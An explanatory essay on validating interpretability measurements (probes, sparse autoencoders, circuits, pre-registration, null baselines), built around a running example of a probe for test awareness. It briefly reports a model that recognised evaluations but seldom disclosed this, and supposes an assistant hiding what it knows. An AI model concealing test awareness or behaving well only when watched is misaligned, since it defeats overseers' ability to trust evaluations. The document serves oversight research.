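# How to validate measurements of a model's internals: falsifiability, auditability, and one proxy or several

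## Measuring what happens inside a model

An internals measurement is a number or label that researchers compute from an AI model's weights or activations and offer as evidence of what the model represents or computes. Weights are the numbers set in training and fixed afterwards, and activations are the numbers the model produces while processing a particular input. Most such measurements come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how a model produces its behaviour. Researchers have used them to look for grammar, factual knowledge, refusal and deception, and more recently for signs that a model detects when it is being tested.

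Measuring a model's internals is appealing because the same behaviour can have different causes. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that two models can give identical answers, one through sound computation and the other through a brittle shortcut. Measuring their internals might distinguish them, but only if the measurement captures what its makers think it captures, and establishing that is usually harder than taking the measurement.

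### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the network produces an activation for each token, which is a vector (an ordered list of numbers). In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, each activation has 4,096 entries. Many measurements use the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), writes the activation after a layer as the sum of the activation before it, the output of the layer's attention heads, and the output of its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. Attention heads carry information from one token to another, and the MLP transforms the information at each token separately.

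A single entry in the vector often responds to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader, so researchers work with directions. A direction is a vector in the same space that mixes the entries in fixed proportions. The dot product of an activation with a direction gives the amount of the activation that lies along it. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to such a direction, and the dot product approximates how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation with known counterexamples, so a measurement that relies on it makes an assumption that may be false for the concept being measured.

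### What the instruments return

A probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to activations to read off one property. They collect labeled inputs, record the activations, and let the fitting procedure choose a direction *w* and an offset *b*. The raw score of a linear probe is *w · h + b*, where *h* is the activation. In an example with three entries instead of several thousand, let *w* = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and *b* = 0, and let any score above 2 mean "test". A prompt with activation (2, 1, 3) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6 and counts as a test. A prompt with activation (1, 4, −0.5) scores 0.6 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.2 and does not. The activation (6, 0, 0) also scores 3.6, though it has little in common with the first, because the score reflects only how far an activation extends along *w*.

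Published probes work in much the same way. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), the direction is the average activation on test prompts minus the average on deployment prompts (those from ordinary use), rescaled to unit length. The threshold is set to maximise the rate of correct alarms minus the rate of false ones. Researchers usually summarise such a probe by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen deployment prompt. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of every model it covers.

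A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns, without labeled data, to approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary: *h* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …, with nearly all the *z* values at zero. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, has its own direction *d* and a strength *z* that depends on the input. For each token, the SAE produces a short list of unnamed latents and their strengths. A person or another language model then reads the texts on which a latent is strongest and proposes a label such as "legal language". That label is a hypothesis, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) complain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers in the field have commonly treated such hypotheses as conclusions. The approximation also loses information. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4's activations were replaced with a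 16-million-latent SAE's approximations of them, and the model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers hold responsible for some behaviour, and it is presented as a diagram. Barez and colleagues describe one in a two-layer model that continues the sequence A B C A B with C. One attention head copies information about each token to the position after it, and a later head uses that information to find what followed the earlier B. Most circuits are less complete, and by the survey's estimate a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance in a behaviour.

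Researchers find and test circuits by intervening on a model's activations. Ablation removes a component's activation or overwrites it, for example with zeros or its average value. Activation patching overwrites it with the matching activation from another run. Both methods produce an effect size, which is the model's score on some metric in the normal run minus its score in the altered run. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate patching with the prompts "the capital of Italy is" and "the capital of France is". If placing an activation from the Italian prompt in the French run moves the answer from Paris towards Rome, the component carries something that distinguishes the two prompts. The experiment cannot detect information the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

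### Why validation is hard

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the property researchers want to know about, which is called the construct. Every score described so far is a proxy. Developers design the training procedure but mostly do not know what mechanisms it produces, so there is no list of true internal variables to check a measurement against, except in small networks that researchers build by hand.

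Anyone who doubts a spam filter's verdict can open the message, but there is no equivalent check for a probe for test awareness. The probe's labels record whether each prompt came from a test or a user, so a high AUROC shows that the probe agrees with those labels, not that the model represents "this is a test." The training prompts can add another problem. One dataset in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) consists of direct questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?" A probe fitted to these could end up responding to talk about evaluations rather than to being in one.

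Instrument faults are also hard to notice. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) documents six that "return a plausible number instead of an error". One arose in a test of whether a given direction lies within the small group of directions that a model uses for moral content. As a check, Reblitz-Richardson ran the test on directions known to be moral, at the token just before the reply of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model. These scored between 0.40 and 0.47, while random directions with the same statistical profile as the model's activations reached 0.557 at their 95th percentile. The test therefore could not distinguish moral directions from random ones at that position. Without the check, a low score would have looked like a finding that a direction had no moral content. Another fault overstated the contribution of individual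 attention heads about threefold. All six faults come from a single research programme, and Reblitz-Richardson established each on only one or two of four models, so they show that such faults occur but not how often.

Human judgement is a weak safeguard here because, as Sharkey and colleagues note, people can find plausible explanations for arbitrarily chosen directions. In one study they cite, annotators gave the same directions in BERT, an early language model, very different meanings depending on which dataset the example texts came from. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts that plausible explanations turn up even for untrained networks.

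### Four questions about a measurement

Calling a measurement "validated" can mean at least four things, and it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for another. A claim is falsifiable if some named, possible result could show it to be wrong. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it reflects the construct it is meant to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats validity as the foundational criterion for any measurement system. The work is auditable if an independent analyst has the records and access needed to repeat it and check the conclusion.

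A result can be reproducible even when the claim drawn from it is too vague to test. Almost any experimental result is compatible with "this latent has something to do with deception", but an experiment could refute "suppressing this latent lowers the rate of false answers on these prompts by at least ten points". Lee and colleagues give a thought experiment in which repetition alone cannot settle what a result means. In a toy set of translation data, every doctor is male and every male is a doctor, so a neuron that tracks "doctor" and one that tracks "male" would behave identically on every run. Only the first reading implies that the model infers gender from profession. A sentence outside the data can distinguish the two readings, and a claim becomes testable when its author states in advance what should happen on that sentence. Lee and colleagues also rate families of methods on falsifiability,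 reproducibility and predictive power. Probing passes on reproducibility and gets a "maybe" on the other two, SAEs fail on reproducibility, and no family meets all three standards. These ratings are the judgement of a position paper, not experimental results.

Experiments do support the low mark for SAEs, however. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and data, varying only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. When the SAEs had 131,000 latents and were trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the latents recurred across seeds. But in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the recurring latents carry most of the signal needed for reconstruction, and that the unstable ones reflect small groups of dimensions that recur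 but that each SAE divides up differently. A claim about such a group may therefore hold on a rerun even if a claim about one of its unstable latents does not.

A test-awareness probe can be reliable and auditable but of doubtful validity. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, fitted probes to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using the standard approach, with benchmark questions as examples of tests and user requests of matched length as examples of deployment. The probe flagged 98.8 percent of the benchmark questions as tests and none of the user requests. Devbunova then had another model rewrite user requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems while keeping their content, and the probe flagged 94.5 percent of these as tests. Rewriting requests in a formal academic tone, without either format, had almost no effect. The pattern held at every layer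 reported, and the code and data are public, so anyone can check it.

The experiment removes the support for a claim of test awareness without refuting it, a distinction Devbunova also makes. A request with four lettered options looks like an exam, and a model might represent it as one, in which case the probe correctly detected a mistaken belief. But a probe that responded only to layout would produce the same figures. A second probe, trained on data in which format no longer revealed the label, flagged only 7.2 percent of the rewritten requests. That is encouraging, but its test prompts came from the same sources as its training prompts, so it may have learned other quirks of those sources.

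Whether a measurement is valid also depends on how strong a claim it is used to support. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports probes on 35 models, with a best AUROC of 0.86. When the researchers added the corresponding direction to the activations of three models, at a single layer, their behavioural measure moved by at most 0.017. The probes are decent evidence that the activations contain the information, but not that the models act on it.

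A measurement may be sound even if outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the company's tests of that model, has a section on measuring evaluation awareness that the model does not put into words. Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, so an outside analyst would need the company's cooperation to repeat the measurement. Without it, readers must take the result on trust.

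### An invented example: the test-awareness probe

In an invented example, a developer is about to release a new assistant. Its researchers take 500 prompts from old safety tests and 500 from user conversations, fit a linear probe to one middle layer, and obtain an AUROC of 0.96 on held-out prompts. They say the probe measures whether the model represents that it is being tested. They then run a new safety test of 400 conversations, in which the assistant behaves well throughout. The probe flags 24 of them, or 6 percent.

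The release depends on that figure. If the probe flags fewer than 10 percent of the conversations, the developer counts the good behaviour as evidence of how the assistant will treat real users and releases it. At 10 percent or more, the developer discards the results and builds a more realistic test, which takes months. A probe that flags conversations too readily would waste those months, while one that misses test awareness would lead the developer to release a model whose good conduct might depend on being watched. The second error is plausible here because a probe with the weakness Devbunova found would give a low figure for any test in a conversational style, regardless of what the model represented internally.

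Asking the assistant would not settle whether it had recognized an evaluation. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy institute's briefing, cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. This is why researchers are interested in a probe, and why they need to know how reliable its 6 percent figure is.

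The developer should first write down the claim and the result that would refute it, since otherwise almost any later outcome can be read as support. The next checks are trials where there is nothing to find, followed by trials where the answer is known. These take fairly little work, and a failure in either can make causal experiments unnecessary. If the probe passes both, interventions can show whether the model uses the direction, and rewritten prompts can rule out other explanations, such as layout. If the probe passes these checks too, the developer can measure how closely the score tracks test awareness across the conditions that matter for release, and decide whether to base the result on one score or several. An outside analyst should review the work last, but can do little unless the developer has kept the prompts, code, thresholds and failed attempts from the start.

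## Stating a claim that evidence could refute

Around 2020, much interpretability research relied on pictures and striking examples. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that this reliance had produced illusory progress, because researchers too rarely checked whether what looked meaningful to them affected the network's behaviour. Others had already called for more rigour, but Leavitt and Morcos also examined how two popular families of methods had misled people and showed how to turn a vague hypothesis into a testable one.

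### The case against intuition

In one or two dimensions, most of a bell curve's mass lies near the centre, but in very many dimensions nearly all of it lies in a thin shell at a fixed distance from the centre. A model's activations have hundreds or thousands of entries, so intuitions from two-dimensional pictures can be badly wrong for them.

A saliency map highlights the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision, such as the ears in a photograph of a cat. Leavitt and Morcos describe a 2018 study in which Adebayo and colleagues replaced networks' trained weights with random ones and, separately, trained networks on shuffled labels. Many saliency methods produced nearly the same maps for these networks as for normally trained ones. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using any information about the network.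 People notice edges, so the maps looked sensible whether or not they reflected the model. In another study, saliency maps did not help people predict a network's answers to questions about images.

Research on single neurons had a similar weakness. One team found a neuron that tracked sentiment in a text-prediction network, but when others removed it, the network could still detect sentiment almost as well. Morcos and colleagues found that neurons responding selectively to one class of input were no more important than neurons with no obvious meaning. Removing many neurons at once, however, suggested that selectivity helps a little. Removal also cannot show whether a network needed to learn selective neurons. To test that, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on selectivity and found that they could largely do without selective neurons and sometimes performed better.

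### Weaker and stronger hypotheses

Leavitt and Morcos take one idea about feature-selective neurons and improve it in steps. The very weak version is that these neurons are "the foundation" of how a network functions. No result could refute this, because "foundation" is undefined. The weak version predicts that feature-selective neurons exist. This is falsifiable, but some would probably appear by chance, and the network might not use them.

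The average version specifies an experiment and its expected result. If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, ablating selective neurons should lower accuracy. The strong version predicts that ablating neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective each neuron is. It also includes a competing hypothesis, that the network relies on directions spread across many neurons. If so, ablating those directions should lower accuracy more than ablating single neurons.

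By this standard, a test-awareness probe with a high AUROC supports only the weak hypothesis that some direction separates the two sets of prompts. Even the strong version gives no figure for how closely the damage must follow selectivity, so one reader could count a loose correlation as success and another could count it as failure.

### What has changed since

Ablation and patching are now routine. Lee and colleagues judge that such causal work comes closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard than heatmaps did, and they rate its hypotheses as weakly to moderately falsifiable. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applies formal statistical tests to six published circuits. Circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand passed, while those discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees.

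Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make falsifiability part of the definition of mechanistic interpretability. They count an explanation as mechanistic only if it is model-level (about the network itself, not the surrounding software), ontic (referring to real entities inside the model), causal-mechanistic (tracing a step-by-step chain from cause to behaviour) and falsifiable (yielding testable predictions). A probe score alone is not an explanation in this sense, because a correlation between a direction and a label leaves out the causal chain.

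Lee and colleagues give a practical reason for each of their three standards. A developer repairing a known fault needs a falsifiable claim about its cause to tell whether the repair addressed the right component. A developer who suspects faulty reasoning behind outputs that look fine needs an interpretation that is reproducible on new inputs, because the apparent flaw may otherwise be noise. To anticipate failures that nobody has seen, a developer needs claims that predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

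They find that current causal work often falls short of falsifiability. Intervening on one feature tends to change several behaviours, and the same intervention can work on one input and fail on a similar one. Several different features may also appear to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose between them. In one case they cite, a "refusal" feature identified from chat-formatted text failed to generalise when the same model read web text. They judge only one family, concept bottleneck models, to be fully falsifiable. These models route their decisions through concepts that experts have labelled in advance, so an expert can correct one concept and see whether the answer changes as it should. Ordinary language models have no such list of concepts to correct.

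### A named result, a threshold and prior commitment

Mechanistic Validity, a May 2026 framework for judging claims that a given component carries out a given computation, includes a falsifiability criterion (C1). The criterion requires researchers to name a specific result that would lead them to give up the claim, set a threshold for that result, and commit to both before collecting the data.

The worked example concerns subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after a plural subject, in GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied language model. The claim is that the MLP block at layer 8 is a primary causal locus for agreement. Researchers test this with interchange intervention accuracy. They run the model on two prompts, one with a singular subject and one with a plural, and copy part of the activation from one run into the other. A search procedure called distributed alignment search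 chooses which part to copy. The score is the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer the hypothesis predicts.

The claim fails unless this score, on 200 held-out prompts, exceeds the score for a random vector by at least 0.10 in at least two of three random seeds. If the random vector scores 0.50, the claim would pass with scores of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.56 but fail with 0.63, 0.58 and 0.56, even though all three are above the baseline. The margin is reasonable for 200 prompts. If both scores are near 0.5 and vary independently, their difference has a standard error of about 0.05, so the required margin is about two standard errors.

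The example does not test whether layer 8 is "primary", though, because it does not compare layer 8 with other components. Layer 8 could beat a random vector even if layer 7 scored twice as high. A second example, in Mechanistic Validity's *Philosophy of Science*, sets an absolute threshold of 0.10 with no baseline, and a random vector might meet it.

The framework lists three common failures in stating what would refute a claim. The first is a condition that is too inclusive, such as "the circuit is real unless ablation fails". A large enough circuit almost never fails ablation, because researchers can always add the missing component back. The second is setting the threshold after seeing the data. The third is a condition too vague to apply, such as a promise to "revisit the claim" if the circuit does not generalise. A subtler problem is metric switching, in which a team registers a threshold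 on one metric, misses it, and reports another.

The framework is more lenient when it applies the rule. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* assesses the field's most thoroughly analysed circuit, a set of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that work out which of two people in a sentence is the indirect object. The circuit's discoverers made concrete predictions, such as that heads labelled "name movers" should copy names, but did not pre-register them. The case study still gives the circuit an "implicit pass" on falsifiability and a fairly favourable verdict overall. Read strictly, the rule would have kept the circuit at "Proposed", because a claim without a pre-registered condition cannot advance past that evidence tier.

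### Two studies with bars fixed in advance

Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* proposes a procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate. The researcher derives a prediction from the mechanism and registers it before generating the test data, then intervenes on the network with proper controls. Finally, the researcher checks whether the claim holds under new conditions without retuning any settings. Bugaud tested the procedure on a mechanism in Elman networks, a simple type of recurrent network. Blind predictions on 300 fresh models reached an AUROC of 0.97, and altering the weights behind the mechanism produced a causal break in all 393 cases.

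Bugaud also rejected 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses against the registered thresholds, which is good evidence that the thresholds could rule out hypotheses. But the procedure is meant for claims about populations of models. A developer with one assistant cannot train 300 fresh copies of it and would have to use fresh prompts instead, which can support a claim only about that assistant.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four numerical thresholds before analysing a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters. The network reads strings of brackets and tracks how deeply they are nested and whether they match. McCann wrote a description that assigned a role to each part of one trained network, then tested it on that network and four others trained from different seeds.

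| What the bar compares | Bar | Original network | Four other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs: gap between predicted probabilities (KL divergence) | below 0.0001 | 0.000174, failed | three passed, one failed |
| Weights: largest mean squared difference after alignment | below 0.001 | 0, could not fail | 0.264 to 0.298, all failed |
| Patching: correlation of predicted and measured effects | above 0.99 | 0.9996, could not fail | 0.52 to 0.69, all failed |
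| Ablation: correlation of predicted and measured losses | above 0.99 | 0.9997, could not fail | same measurement as for patching |

On the original network, only the output threshold was a real test. The weights matched perfectly because the description consisted of that network's own weights with labels attached. The description missed the output threshold by a factor of 1.74. McCann reported a near miss, left the threshold unchanged, and traced most of the gap to the output that counts nesting depth.

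A threshold set in advance is of little use unless a plausible result could miss it. For the patching threshold, McCann had planned to predict each component's effect with attribution patching, a shortcut that estimates the effect from a gradient. Across five networks, the predictions correlated with the measured effects at between −0.63 and 0.59, far below the threshold of 0.99. McCann then switched to integrated gradients, and the correlations rose above 0.9995. But integrated gradients equals the measured effect by mathematical identity, apart from small numerical error, so its predictions could not miss the threshold on the original network, as McCann acknowledges.

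The failures on the other four networks led to the paper's main idea. By the usual measure, SAEs trained on different networks had learned the same features, with at least 98 percent matching at the later layers. Yet an SAE trained on one network reconstructed another's activations worse than a constant average would have. McCann proposed that the networks compute the same function in coordinates rotated relative to one another, and fitting a single rotation restored the reconstruction almost to its original quality. McCann formed this hypothesis after seeing the failures, so they could not confirm it. Stronger support came from nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small public language model, where a rotation again restored most of the reconstruction quality.

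### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if it would probably have exposed a claim as false, had the claim been false. McCann's unfailable bars are extreme cases of tests that are not severe. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to model internals. It says researchers should ask how likely their method is to reveal that a mechanism is absent when it is.

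Passing a test supports a claim more strongly if the claim would probably fail when false. Suppose a claim has a 50 percent chance of being true and, if true, would pass a test 95 percent of the time. If it would also pass 90 percent of the time when false, a pass raises the probability that it is true to only about 51 percent. If it would pass just 5 percent of the time when false, a pass raises that probability to 95 percent.

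Devbunova's first probe passed a weak test, one that a probe detecting only layout would also have passed. Rewriting the user requests made the test hard to pass by detecting layout alone, and the probe then failed.

No finite set of data can refute a claim with certainty, so researchers rely on statistical tests with known error rates. *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances* (2023) makes this point about Karl Popper's strict standard of falsification, and traces severe testing to him. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a statistical test for interpretability. Researchers apply their method to many randomised models and count how often the resulting explanation fits at least as well as the one for the real model. The p-value is that count plus one, divided by the number of randomised models plus one. If two of 99 randomised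 models do this well, the p-value is 3/100. How severe a test is depends on which alternative the researcher has in mind. This one is severe against the possibility that the explanation comes from random computation, but a layout-reading probe would pass it easily.

Vilas and colleagues advise researchers to ask whether another plausible mechanism would produce the same result, and to make predictions that would differ for an untrained model. They also recommend trying a method on a system whose design is known. Mechanistic Validity warns about circuits that researchers both discover and evaluate by activation patching. Such a circuit has passed the test that selected it, which is much weaker evidence than passing an independent test.

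### Exploration, and who takes the blame for a failed test

One objection to requiring every project to begin with a threshold is that researchers often do not know what to look for until they have looked. McCann could not have registered the rotation hypothesis at the start because nobody had thought of it, and the requirement would suppress such findings.

The usual reply is that researchers may explore one set of data however they like but must test the resulting claim on data they have not seen. The two papers that argue most strongly for strict tests both accept exploration. Leavitt and Morcos call intuition an indispensable first step, and Vilas and colleagues value incomplete sketches of a mechanism as guides to further work. I see no serious conflict between exploration and strict tests as long as authors label exploratory results as exploratory.

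In pre-registration, researchers record their hypotheses and analysis plan before seeing the results, so others can see that the results didn't shape them. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) fixed in advance the smallest effect that would count and the rule for reaching a verdict. The result was the opposite of the prediction, and because the rule was already fixed, readers have less reason to suspect that someone steered the analysis. For *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a study of choices in circuit analysis, researchers even drafted abstracts for both possible outcomes.

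A registered plan can still be a poor one. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* gives the example of predicting how often people will re-post a message on social media. A model that predicts whether a post will reach ten re-posts can be nearly 100 percent accurate, because few posts do. A model that predicts the number of re-posts explains only about 35 percent of the variation. A researcher could honestly register the easier target and report an impressive figure. In internals research, a probe test may take only minutes, so someone could also run it privately and register the plan afterwards. The best protection is to register the plan before the data exist. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) designated certain random seeds for replication before training any models on them, and left the resulting models unexamined.

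The philosophers Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine argued that no experiment tests a hypothesis in isolation. If ablating a component has little effect, the component may play no part in the behaviour, the ablation method may be unsuitable, or the prompts may not engage the mechanism. A researcher who wants to keep the claim can always blame the method or the prompts.

No procedure removes this problem entirely, but researchers can limit it by deciding beforehand which excuses for a failed prediction they will accept. *Natural Ungrokking* does this with validity gates, which check that the instrument or intervention is working. If a gate fails, the paper labels the prediction "unscoreable", which is neither a pass nor a failure. If the gate holds, a failed prediction counts as a failure. The paper registered seven results that could refute a group of predictions outright, and two of them occurred.

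Excuses added to a claim after the results are in should count against it. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow from the physicist David Deutsch the idea that a good explanation is hard to vary. They score an explanation *E* as log Acc(*E*) − *k*(*E*), where Acc(*E*) is the probability it gives to the observed data and *k*(*E*) is its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises this score. Adding "except on multiple-choice prompts" to a claim about test awareness improves its fit to Devbunova's data but also makes it more complex. There is no agreed way to measure the complexity of such a sentence, so the formula is more useful as a reminder to count added complexity against a claim than as a calculation. A simpler check, following the philosopher Imre Lakatos, is whether the amended claim predicts anything new. For example, if the model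 really interpreted the rewritten requests as exams, it should classify them as exams when asked about them in a separate run.

### A claim sheet for the test-awareness probe

The developer in the running example already knows the probe's AUROC and the 6 percent figure from the new safety test, so both results are part of discovery. To confirm a claim, the developer needs to write it down before gathering new prompts to test it on.

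The claim should be narrow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's three conditions for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and the representation must be capable of being wrong. The sheet below tests only the first condition. It also states its scope, as *FlyHack* (2026) recommends after tests on a model of the fly's visual system led to different conclusions depending on the intervention and trained network chosen.

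| Entry | What the developer writes before collecting data |
|---|---|
| Claim | The probe's score shows whether the assistant has the information that a conversation is a test, regardless of layout. |
| Scope | This version of the assistant, in English-language conversations. |
| Direction and layer | The saved direction *w* and cut-off, at layer 20 of 40, on the last token before the reply. No refitting. |
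| Data | 300 new safety tests in the style of the 400 conversations, and 300 new user requests rewritten as exam questions. None come from the sources of the training prompts. |
| Validity gate | In separate runs, the developer asks the assistant whether each prompt is a test. Only prompts it classifies correctly count. With fewer than 200 of either kind, the result is unscoreable. |
| Baseline | 1,000 random directions with the same statistical profile as the activations, each with a cut-off chosen by the probe's own rule. |
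| Threshold | The probe flags at least 70 percent of the tests and at most 20 percent of the rewritten requests. Its rate of correct alarms minus its rate of false ones beats the 95th percentile of the random directions by at least 0.10. |
| Result that ends the claim | Missing any of these thresholds. The 6 percent figure then plays no part in the release decision. |
| Already known | The AUROC of 0.96 and the 6 percent figure. |
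| Left open | Whether the assistant acts on this information, which takes interventions with identification assumptions of their own. |

The 70 percent threshold comes from the release decision, for which the developer wants to know whether the assistant recognised fewer than 10 percent of the 400 conversations as tests. The probe flagged 24 of them, or 6 percent. If it catches only 60 percent of such cases and raises no false alarms, the true rate is 0.06 / 0.60, or exactly 10 percent, so the probe has to catch more than 60 percent. With 200 prompts, a probe that truly catches 60 percent would reach 70 percent by chance well under 1 percent of the time. Any false alarms among the 24 would make the true rate lower, so ignoring them can only overstate it.

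The 20 percent limit is more of a judgement call. It is far below the rate at which Devbunova's first probe flagged rewritten requests, and somewhat above the rate for the format-balanced probe. The gate is imperfect too. Asking about a test may make the assistant notice cues it would otherwise have missed, and an assistant that hides what it knows would give wrong answers. If it denied recognising most of the tests, too few would qualify for the result to be scored, and the developer would have no grounds for release.

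## Checking that the measure finds nothing where nothing is there

The 1,000 random directions on the claim sheet are a null baseline, a version of the measurement with nothing real to find. Researchers run the same procedure on the baseline and the real case, then compare the two scores. If the scores are close, the real case's score is poor evidence for the claim, because something the two cases share is enough to produce that score.

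In a well-known example from neuroscience, Craig Bennett and colleagues placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner in 2009, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran an analysis that was standard at the time. The analysis flagged parts of the salmon's brain as responding to emotion, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number that would pass by luck. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues ran a similar test on a BERT model with random weights, using 300 sentences from film reviews. Some directions in the model's activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance.

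Correcting for the number of comparisons would remove those correlations, but other false findings would remain. Researchers can use a null to detect different false findings depending on what they randomise.

| Null | What researchers do | False finding it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Score random directions in place of the learned one | A score that almost any direction would reach |
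| Shuffled labels | Reassign the labels at random and refit the probe | A fit that comes from the probe's flexibility or from trying many layers |
| Untrained weights | Apply the same method to a network with random weights | Structure that comes from the input or the architecture |
| Frozen random components | Train the instrument with one part fixed at random values | Credit for a learned part that the score does not depend on |

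### Random directions

Similarity scores mean little without a random baseline. To check whether two sparse autoencoders learned the same latents, researchers often match each latent in one to the closest latent in the other and record the cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two directions after rescaling both to length 1. Random directions also have a closest match, and its cosine similarity is roughly √(2 ln *m* / *d*) for *m* random candidates in *d* dimensions. With 500 candidates, that is about 0.31 in 128 dimensions but only 0.06 in 4,096.

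A similarity of 0.30 can be no better than chance or well above it, depending on how similar random directions are. In the 128-dimensional network studied in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, random directions reached about 0.30, while trained SAEs agreed at 0.73. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), different types of sparse SAE agreed at about 0.30, but random directions reached only 0.05.

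Activations usually spread much further along some directions than others. Random directions drawn without accounting for this can be too weak a baseline, so Reblitz-Richardson gave the random directions in the moral-content test the same statistical profile as the activations.

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

A linear probe on activations with 4,096 entries can separate 1,000 training prompts perfectly under almost any labelling, because it has more weights than prompts. Researchers therefore score probes on held-out prompts, where a probe fitted to shuffled labels should have an AUROC near 0.5. With 100 held-out prompts of each kind, the AUROC of an uninformative probe typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.04. A developer who tried 40 layers and reported the best could see nearly 0.59 by chance if the layers varied independently, so the test with shuffled labels also has to try all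 40 layers and report the best.

An ordinary shuffle misses another problem, which arises when the same items appear in the training and test data. A probe for parts of speech might score well by memorising that "dog" is a noun. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe could achieve this way. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang then defined

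selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

On the first layer of the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2 percent on real tags and 71.2 percent on random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes are about equally accurate on real tags, but the second can also memorise most random tags, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. Linear probes were 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second.

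A probe that reads layout, like Devbunova's first one, could easily have high selectivity, because layout is a real pattern, unlike random labels. Barez and colleagues therefore go too far when they take high selectivity to indicate that a representation genuinely encodes the property being probed for.

Low selectivity can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that extracts a property by prompting the model scored 74.48 percent on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on a control task comes only from the probe. Activations contain information about which word the model is processing, so a method that extracts this information well will also do well on the control.

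### Untrained networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used both shuffled labels and untrained weights in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which Leavitt and Morcos later drew on. In one test, they randomised an image network's layers one after another, starting at the output. Maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same however many layers they randomised.

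Whether integrated gradients passed depended on how the researchers compared the maps. Its maps still looked like the originals, and their absolute values remained correlated with those of the originals. But when the researchers included the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

Whether a method passes a null test can also depend on the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports tests on images containing several objects, with networks trained to classify only one of them. Guided Backpropagation passed these tests, because its maps highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and looked different for a random one. If an image contains only one object, a sound method might highlight it for both networks and so fail the test.

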